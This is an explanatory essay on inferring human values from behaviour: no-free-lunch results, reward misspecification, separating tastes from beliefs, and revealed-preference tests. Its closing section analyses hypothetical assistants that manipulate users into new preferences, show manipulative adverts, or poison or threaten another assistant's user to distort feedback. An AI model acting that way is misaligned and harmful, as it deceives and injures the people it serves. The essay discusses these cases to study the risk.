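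New circumstances don't help here, although they helped with the ambiguities of shaping. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to learn from his actions. They apply an earlier theorem to show how much is at stake. Whatever policy $\pi$ an assistant follows on somebody's behalf, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

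$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong stall for somebody can reduce his reward by 2. A newcomer who knows nothing about his values can limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and she can't get that limit any lower.

Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue in three steps that it doesn't pick out the sensible pair:

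1. Anybody who has a compatible pair can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A program for a degenerate pair needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever he does". These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The sensible pair contains more. It specifies how far each action falls short of the person's best option, and so how strong each bias is, which the behaviour alone doesn't settle.

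They prove the first two steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple recipe. The problem posed by the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. That pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one, so favoring simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Counting a program's running time wouldn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow the reversed one.

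### Adding assumptions about people

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a mistake.

Two such assumptions rule out every row of the table except the sensible one. The first is that people generally satisfy their own values better than a planner that ignores or reverses those values would, which rules out the second, fourth and fifth rows. The second is that the value of a meal doesn't depend on whether anybody called, which rules out the third. The first assumption is hard to doubt, but the second could easily be false, since the man may enjoy the cook's company. The newcomer can therefore easily dismiss the wildest readings, but choosing between "he can't refuse"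 and "he likes to be asked" depends on an assumption that reasonable people would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

The newcomer could also study mistakes in situations where she knows what people want. She might watch residents play a board game for a prize, see how often a bystander's shout leads them to make a bad move, and assume that they are as easily distracted at lunch. This gives her evidence about the planner only if people err in the same way in both settings and she is right about what they want from the game.

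Armstrong and Mindermann show with a poker example that the second condition can fail. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she was counting cards or reading Bob's face, provided the observer could tell what each part of the reasoning represented.

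The simplest remedy is to ask the man, who can tell the newcomer that he wishes the cook would leave him alone. Formally, his words are also behaviour, and a planner that always says the opposite of the truth would fit them too, so she needs to assume that he is sincere and knows himself. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a complete utility function from human behaviour, one participant suggests first learning how people want their lives to go and using that to learn the rest. The post's author replies that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want to live. They could be wrong about that too. For example, people say they want no outside influence on their values, but some might be better off if they heard an AI system's arguments.

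People's statements about their values can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes people's answers about their own values, and participants in the same discussion suspect that the order in which people hear moral arguments could change even their considered life goals. The newcomer should give statements most weight when they are specific, when the speaker gains nothing by them, and when they explain something odd the speaker does, as Beth's would if she said she took the long road to avoid the doughnuts.

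### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Suppose the newcomer's assumptions are reasonable and her choice model is only slightly wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured how much such an error matters. They simulated people who each had one bias, such as optimism, an illusion of control or a short planning horizon, and who moved through small random environments with 64 possible reward functions.

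The bias often helped when the observer knew it exactly. After 30 observed steps, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. A driving simulation shows why. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer considered four possible reward functions, starting with a 25% probability for the true one. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer's probability for the true one stayed at about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the probability typically rose to about 50%.

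When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, she could do worse than if she had ignored their behaviour and kept her prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid takes a small reward nearby because he doesn't see the large one farther off, and the observer concludes that the large one can't be worth much more. Each further step makes her more confident in this mistake, whereas she would have stayed unsure if she had kept her prior. In many cases, an inexact model of the bias worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This was true when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when she modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula. Chan and colleagues note that she would still need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

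Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a gloomier conclusion by considering the worst case. The observer assumes a choice model $f$, but people really follow $g$, so she settles on some reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. They ask how far apart $R_h$ and $R^*$ can be, using a STARC distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a Boltzmann model, the distance is sure to stay small only if people behave exactly as Boltzmann-rational agents with slightly different rewards would.

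A wrong $\beta$ passes this test, because an observer who knows all the choice probabilities gets only the scale of the reward wrong. But a discount factor that is wrong by any amount fails it. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is then possible, and they prove the same for errors about how actions change the state.

Planning with an inferred reward can go wrong if the discount factor differs from the one used to infer it. In the harbour example, the resident's discount factor is 0.5, but suppose the newcomer thinks it is 0.51. She can add potential shaping to any reward that fits his behaviour without worsening the fit, even with a potential of −1,000 at the harbour. If she infers this shaped reward and later plans with it using the correct discount factor, the shaping no longer cancels. Each day that ends at the harbour counts for $0.01 \times 1{,}000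 = 10$ less, far more than the 2 he gains by being there, so she would keep him away from the place he likes best.

That reward function values the walk to the harbour at −510 and the walk back at 1,000, so a newcomer who considered only moderate rewards would have rejected it. With a potential of 4, the same mistake shifts the harbour's value by 0.04. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true reward. The theorems are therefore most worrying for an observer who will accept any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

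They also prove that two Boltzmann-rational people can behave almost identically while their rewards are far apart. Suppose one resident prefers A to B by 0.001 and another prefers B to A by the same amount. With $\beta = 2$, the first chooses A on 50.05% of days and the second on 49.95%. A STARC distance ignores the size of preferences, so it is large for these two. A newcomer who confused them would lower either resident's reward by only 0.001 per lunch, so the result matters less in this example than in the theory.

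An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes reducing such errors by adding known biases to the choice model by hand or by trying to learn the model from data. But learning it from the same behaviour used to infer the reward brings back the planner problem.

### Separating tastes from beliefs

Economists have made progress on the narrower question of whether an analyst can tell what people want from what they believe, assuming people maximise expected reward given their own beliefs. Rawat and Rust observe that there is little work on whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs. In the tennis study, the researchers took it as known that the players wanted to win and attributed their poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs.

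*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) shows that choices between pairs of options can identify both tastes and beliefs, if the analyst sees choices from every possible pair. Suppose a resident can take either a ticket that pays 1 if A is open today or a sure payment of 0.6. If he takes the ticket on 40% of mornings, then on about 40% of mornings he thinks the chance that A is open is above 0.6. By varying the sure payment, the analyst can learn how the resident's beliefs about A vary from day to day. Gambles on other events reveal the rest of his beliefs, and the sure things reveal his tastes up to level and scale.

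People also don't always pay full attention. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who decide how much effort to spend on learning what an option is worth. The analyst sees some characteristics that affect the value of the options and others that affect the cost of attention. In the benchmark case, where people who look alike to the analyst have the same tastes, she can recover part of their tastes and the cost of attention even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown to her. Without knowing their beliefs, she can recover only some features of the rest of their tastes. If she does identify all of their tastes and the cost of attention, she can also work out what they believed, including any mistaken beliefs.

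*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) warns that the option people choose most often need not be the best one for them. Its method compares choices from pairs with choices from sets of three. The analyst looks at how the ratio of a resident's visits to place A to his visits to place B changes when place C opens. The ratio would stay the same if he were Boltzmann-rational, so she can use the change to learn how he decides. With his choices from all sets of two and three, she can recover his underlying preference and predict his choices from larger sets.

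These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because each one assumes a particular kind of planner and then derives what can be inferred from the data. They also use much richer data than the newcomer has, such as choices between every possible pair of gambles. She sees only that three stalls are nearly always open.

### Checking choices for consistency

She can at least test whether a resident's choices are consistent with pursuing some stable goal. *Revealed preference* theory, which Krishnamurthy applies to IRL, offers such a test for a buyer with a budget. On day $k$, the buyer faces prices $\alpha_k$ and buys quantities $\beta_k$. He is a *utility maximiser* if there is one utility function, rising with every good, under which each day's $\beta_k$ is the best he could have bought for the same money.

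Suppose a man buys bread and fruit on two days:

| | Prices of bread and fruit | What he buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 bread, 2 fruit | 5 | 4 |
| Day 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 bread, 1 fruit | 5 | 4 |

On day 1 he could have bought the second basket and had a unit of money left over, so he must prefer the first basket. On day 2 he could have bought the first basket and had money left over, so he must prefer the second. No utility function that rises with both goods is consistent with both choices.

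The economist Sydney Afriat proved that such cycles are the only thing that can go wrong. A finite record fits some utility function of this kind exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ (how good each basket is) and $\lambda_k > 0$ (what extra money is worth to the buyer that day) such that, for every pair of days $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s \le \phi_k + \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k).$$

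In the example, the other day's basket always costs 1 less, so the inequalities require $\phi_2 \le \phi_1 - \lambda_1$ and $\phi_1 \le \phi_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \le 0$, which is impossible. When numbers that satisfy the inequalities exist, a computer can find them by linear programming and construct a utility function from them. That function is one of many that fit the man's choices, and its values show the order of his preferences but not their strength.

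A failure doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. If the newcomer had pooled the purchases of two people, one who prefers fruit and one who prefers bread, the combined record could fail even though each person was consistent. She should test individuals before the town. One man's record could also fail because his tastes changed between the two days.

Passing the test proves even less. Nobody can fail if prices never change. The test detects only contradictions within the record, so people who make consistent mistakes pass. A man who buys fruit every day because he wrongly believes it cures his headaches will pass, as will a whole town that believes it. So will somebody who reliably picks what is worst by his own values, because his purchases are the same as those of a man with the opposite values.

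### Assistants that interfere with the evidence

An assistant that learns people's values while acting on their behalf has a further problem, because it can change the behaviour from which it learns. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The system needn't be badly mistaken for this to happen. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a resident's present tastes are his real ones, and serving them is worth 0.6 a day. It could instead persuade him to want a snack that it can always supply. By his new tastes, that life is worth 1.0 a day, and by his old ones 0.598. If the assistant gives the new tastes a 1% chance of being what he really values once he has them, persuading him is worth

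$$0.01 \times 1.0 + 0.99 \times 0.598 = 0.602,$$

which is more than 0.6. A resident who doesn't choose perfectly gives it a stronger reason to take over, since it could also make him pursue his real tastes more effectively.

When several AI assistants are learning what people want, one may gain by distorting what another learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, an informal summary of a research paper, gives the example of two people in a pandemic who want different mixes of two types of vaccine. Each has an AI assistant that has to learn its user's preferences from what people say before both assistants make vaccines. One assistant can poison the other's user so that he gives no feedback. His assistant then can't learn what he wants, which changes the vaccines it makes.

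The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, under which each assistant assumes that all people have similar reward functions. An assistant can then learn about its own user from what the other user says, but only if it hasn't silenced him. Suppose silencing him is worth 2 to the assistant. It will silence him if it thinks the two users' tastes are unrelated, because hearing him is then worth nothing, but if it thinks their tastes are similar, hearing him may be worth 3, and it leaves him alone.

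The summary lists several weaknesses. Once the assistant has learned most of what it can, hearing the other user may be worth only 1, and poisoning him becomes worthwhile again. Influence may be worth more than information from the start. The assistant may interrogate him relentlessly, or threaten him and learn from whether he gives in. The users' tastes may also differ, as they do among the people who gather on the square in the evening. Readers of the summary added that the remedy weakens as the number of people grows, because an assistant that has heard enough of them loses little by manipulating the rest. If several assistants reason this way about the same people, none of them can learn from those people's behaviour.

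The summary also contains a theorem that if a manipulator can make somebody behave in any way it likes, and its choice doesn't depend on what he wants, then his behaviour reveals nothing about his values. Even the possibility of manipulation weakens the evidence. With $\beta = 2$, a visit to A is normally about 1.8 times as likely from a resident who prefers A as from one with the values of A and B exchanged. If there is an even chance that somebody is sending the resident to A regardless of his preferences, the ratio falls to 1.2. The newcomer has to allow for this even if nobody has interfered, because she can't tell from the visit whether anybody has.
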